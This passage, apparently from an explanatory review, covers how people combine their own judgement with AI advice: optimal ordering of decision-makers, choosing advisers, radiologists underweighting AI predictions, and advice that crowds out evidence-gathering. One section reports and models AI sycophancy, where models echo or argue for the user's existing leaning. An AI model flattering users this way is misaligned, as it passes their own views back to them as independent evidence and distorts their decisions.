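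Engineers working on distributed detection, where several sensors or people jointly test a hypothesis, have studied how to order unequal agents that don't make these errors of interpretation. The agents in their models know one another's decision rules, which they choose together to minimize the team's risk. Papastavrou and Athans (1992), in *On optimal distributed decision architectures in a hypothesis testing environment*, asked whether the better of two agents should always decide last. They call an agent better if, for any rate of wrong acceptances, it accepts at least as many sound manuscripts as the other.

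They proved that the better agent should decide last when signals follow exponential distributions with different rates. For Gaussian signals of the kind used here, their numerical analysis gave the same answer, but they could not prove it.

The rule fails for some other signals. In a counterexample from the same paper, adapted here to manuscript review, the weaker reviewer gets one of three signals.

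| Weaker reviewer's signal | If the manuscript is sound | If it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 10% |
| Neutral | 40% | 40% |
| Bad | 10% | 50% |

With an even prior and equal costs, the weaker reviewer alone errs 30% of the time and the better one 25%. The error rate is 21.25% if the weaker reviewer advises and the better one decides, and 20% if they swap roles. Swapping helps because an adviser has to give a verdict, so the weaker reviewer must count a neutral signal as good or bad, which misleads the decider. When deciding last, the weaker reviewer can follow the advice if the signal is neutral and mostly rely on the signal otherwise.

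The best order also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If rejecting a sound manuscript is 2.5 times as bad as accepting an unsound one, the better reviewer should decide. With the original weighting of errors, the better reviewer should also decide if the adviser can choose among three messages instead of two. The weaker reviewer can then report that its signal is neutral, and the error rate falls to 19.7%, as low as if the decider had seen both signals. Papastavrou and Athans had expected richer messages to favor the better agent as adviser, since less of its information would be lost.

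The wrong order can multiply the error rate by any factor, but in the paper's examples the largest factors occur when errors are very rare. In one case, the wrong order raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Placing the better agent last is therefore a reasonable default when both agents use each other's information well.

### Choosing an adviser

People can often choose which AI to consult. Suppose a decider has two possible advisers who differ only in their priors. Their verdicts differ only if the signal falls between their two thresholds, in which case the adviser with the lower prior on unsoundness accepts and the other rejects. Let g0 and g1 be the probabilities of such a signal for unsound and sound manuscripts. As before, D0 and D1 are the probabilities that advice changes the decision. Seo and colleagues prove that the adviser with the lower prior is the better choice exactly when

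g1 D1 / (g0 D0) ≥ c10 p0 / (c01 (1 − p0))

A decider who doesn't know p0 uses its own prior on the right-hand side, and can choose the wrong adviser as a result. With p0 = 0.3, equal costs and noise level 1, suppose a decider with the best prior of 0.23 can choose between advisers with priors of 0.30 and 0.38. The left-hand side is 0.36, which is below the true odds of 0.43, so the adviser at 0.38 is better. But 0.36 is above the decider's own odds of 0.30, so it picks the other adviser. Its error rate is then 22.28% instead of 21.86%, and two agents with accurate priors would have done better. Seo and colleagues find that, with equal noise levels, a decider with the best prior always makes this mistake.

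They also report that a decider with the best prior and less noise than its adviser always chooses the best adviser. This doesn't hold when their criterion is applied to the earlier expert example, where the best adviser starts from 0.24 but an expert who starts from 0.74 would prefer one who starts from 0.30.

They take these mistakes as a reason for a planner who knows the true prior to assign the advisers. But a decider has to know the advisers' priors to apply the criterion at all, and could use that knowledge to interpret their verdicts correctly.

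Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, study a more careful observer, who knows that other people have different priors and is unsure what they are. The state is a number, and each source reports its best estimate of it. A source's estimate mixes its signal with its prior. If the source's noise level is σ² and the observer's uncertainty about the source's prior has variance V, the estimate is as useful to the observer as a direct signal with noise level

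σ² + σ⁴V

The second term grows with σ⁴ because poorly informed sources rely more on their priors. The observer therefore has to choose between well-informed sources and sources it understands well. In Sethi and Yildiz's example, a promotion committee may learn more from a senior generalist whose standards it knows than from a young specialist. If the specialist has noise level 0.5 and V = 4, while the generalist has noise level 1 and V = 0.1, the formula gives 1.5 for the specialist and 1.1 for the generalist.

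It does not matter how much a source's prior differs from the observer's, as long as the observer knows the source's prior. A strongly biased AI adviser can therefore be a good source if the observer is familiar with its bias. By the same formula, a new and more accurate version may at first be less useful than the old one, because the observer does not yet know its bias.

Every consultation also teaches the observer something about the source's prior. If the observer's own signal has noise level 1, a single consultation would reduce the specialist's V from 4 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 1.0, which is below the generalist's total. But an observer who always picks the best source for the current case would keep asking the generalist and never discover this. In the full model, sources' noise levels change from case to case, so observers sometimes consult less familiar sources. If the initial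 uncertainty about priors is low enough, observers eventually consult whoever is best informed in each case. Otherwise, each observer tends to settle on a few familiar sources, and a population can split into groups that never consult one another.

### What radiologists did with AI advice

Models of the chain assume a particular way of using advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how 227 professional radiologists used advice from an AI. The radiologists read chest X-rays and reported how likely each of several conditions was. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the history, so radiologists who saw it had information the AI lacked. The study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion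 of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' reports about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the reports more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was uncertain.

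To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model

log odds after advice = b × (evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × (radiologist's own log odds)

A Bayesian would have b = d = 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The best estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists treated 10-to-1 evidence from the AI as if it were only 1.8 to 1. They also showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues analyze, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray.

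Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who underweights new evidence still moves in the right direction and never goes too far. Overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's can cause worse mistakes. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the AI gives one patient a 30% chance, and a radiologist who has already considered all the evidence the AI used, and more, puts the chance at 50%. The AI adds nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. But 30% is well above the base rate, so it looks like new evidence favoring the condition by 3.9 to 1. Even with a weight of 0.26, it raises the radiologist's estimate to 59%.

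Agarwal and colleagues used the fitted model to sort readings by whether ignoring the overlap should make the AI's advice helpful or harmful. They then compared the radiologists' error, the average distance between the reported probability and the standard, with and without the advice.

| Predicted effect of the advice | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25.1% | −0.095 |
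| Could be either | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Harmful | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which explains the lack of an average effect. The effect also varied by radiologist, and 48% did better with the advice than without it.

These results favor dividing cases between the AI and radiologists over putting them in sequence. In the policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculate, the AI decides alone when its prediction is clear, and most of the remaining cases go to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. Even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, radiologists take part in only about half of the cases. If they correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The policy could also differ for newer systems, since one that reads the clinical history would leave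 radiologists with less private information to add.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about fact-checking. Its best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction adds almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. People responded too little to confident predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The urn experiments found a similar pattern when the predecessors were human.

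### One weight for every case

A decider should rely less on an AI when the decider knows something the AI does not. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue that people instead tend to average their own prediction and the algorithm's with constant weights, whether or not they have valuable private information.

A simple example shows how much accuracy this loses. Suppose the AI's predictions always have an error variance of 1. The human's predictions have an error variance of 4 in half of the cases and 0.25 in the other half, where the human has private information. All errors are independent.

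| | No private information | Private information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.00 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| AI alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best constant weight on the AI (68%) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Best weight for each case (80% or 20%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Giving the AI's advice a constant weight is more accurate on average than relying on either the human or the AI alone, which may be why people keep doing it. But when the human has private information, the constant weight nearly doubles the error compared with ignoring the AI. Training people to trust the AI more or less in general can't fix this, because any such change would increase the error either when the human has private information or when they don't.

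### When advice replaces looking for evidence

In all of these models and experiments, the human has the same evidence whether or not the AI gives advice. In practice, a reviewer who has seen an AI's opinion may read the manuscript less carefully. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decider who reasons perfectly but must spend time or effort to get further evidence. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, they ask whether advice can make the final decision worse, not counting the effort it saves.

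When the unknown fact has only two possible values, they prove that advice never lowers the expected quality of the decision, even if it leads the decider to look for less evidence. This holds for any set of options and payoffs and a broad class of costs. It covers a reviewer who wants to know only whether a manuscript is sound.

With three possible values, the guarantee fails. In the paper's example, a patient has a mild illness with probability 30%, a condition that makes treatment dangerous with probability 60%, or a severe illness with probability 10%. Treatment is worth 1 for the mild illness, −3 for the condition that makes it dangerous, and 3 for the severe illness. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding. The decision is then worth 0.364 on average, or 0.120 after subtracting the 0.244 cost of testing.

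Now an AI tells the doctor for certain whether the illness is severe. If it is, the doctor treats. If not, the dangerous condition is twice as likely as the mild illness, so testing is no longer worth the cost and the doctor does nothing. The decision is then worth 0.300, or 17.6% less, because patients with the mild illness never get treatment. The doctor is still better off overall because they spend nothing on tests.

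Chen and colleagues show that whenever harmful advice of this kind exists, there is a way to make the AI steadily more informative that makes decisions worse before they get better. Making advice easier to understand can also make decisions worse. These losses involve no bias or misplaced trust, so teaching people to reason better would not remove them. An organization could detect the problem by tracking how many tests people order after they see the AI's advice.

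### An adviser that knows what the decider wants to hear

In the basic chain, the adviser speaks before it has any information about the decider. But people often tell an AI what they think before it gives advice, and language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). The advice then partly repeats the decider's own view.

Suppose a reviewer's own reading of a manuscript is right 70% of the time and an AI's is right 80% of the time, but half of the time the AI repeats what the reviewer said. If both say the manuscript is sound, the AI's agreement multiplies the odds of soundness by only 1.5, rather than 4. A reviewer who treats the AI's agreement as independent will be 90% sure that the manuscript is sound, but should be 78% sure. If the AI disagrees, it can't have been repeating the reviewer, so its disagreement still shifts the odds by a factor of 4. A reviewer who accounts for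 the repetition can therefore still learn a good deal from a sycophantic AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how chatting with an AI affected the decisions of 1,500 people, who each faced ten of 30 tasks, including investment choices, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either chatted with an AI or did not. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

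When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less but still did not become wider than it was without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think people allow for the sycophancy they are used to and still learn from the AI. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than others, which fits this explanation. The experiment measured average choices, so it doesn't rule out harm to unusually trusting people.

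### Recording the human's judgement first

Organizations could ask people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. None of these studies directly tested whether this improves the final decision. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, every participant stated a leaning first, including those who never chatted with the AI. In one of the three versions of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of conditions affected diagnostic quality, but this version can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.

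The news-labelling experiment that Lu and co-authors analyzed suggests that recording a judgement first makes people hold on to it. That should help when people have good private information, which those participants lacked.

A clearer use of a recorded judgement is to let someone else combine it with the AI's. Papastavrou and Athans prove that two agents in sequence do at least as well as two agents who send separate verdicts to a center with no signal of its own, because the last agent in a sequence can use all the detail in its own signal. The proof requires the decider to weigh the advice correctly. The following error rates are for two agents with independent signals, noise level 1, an even prior and equal costs.

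| Arrangement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 30.9% |
| Sequence, decider uses the radiologists' weights | 28.2% |
| Separate verdicts, combined by a good rule | 27.1% |
| Sequence, decider weighs the advice correctly | 25.8% |
| Separate probabilities, combined correctly | 24.0% |

When the decider underweights advice as much as the radiologists did, separate verdicts are better than a sequence. Separate probabilities are better than either because they keep all the information in both signals. With separate verdicts, the rule is to accept only if both agents accept, and each agent uses a lower threshold than it would alone.

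The radiology data support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's in a simple regression, which accounts for the overlap between them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.88 and the AI alone scored 0.85. They fitted the regression to the same cases they scored it on, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

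For this to work, the AI must give its judgement before seeing the human's. Otherwise, a sycophantic model could repeat the human's opinion, which would then be counted twice. People might also change what they report once they know a formula will adjust it. For example, a radiologist who expects the formula to discount an unusual finding could exaggerate it. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to future work.
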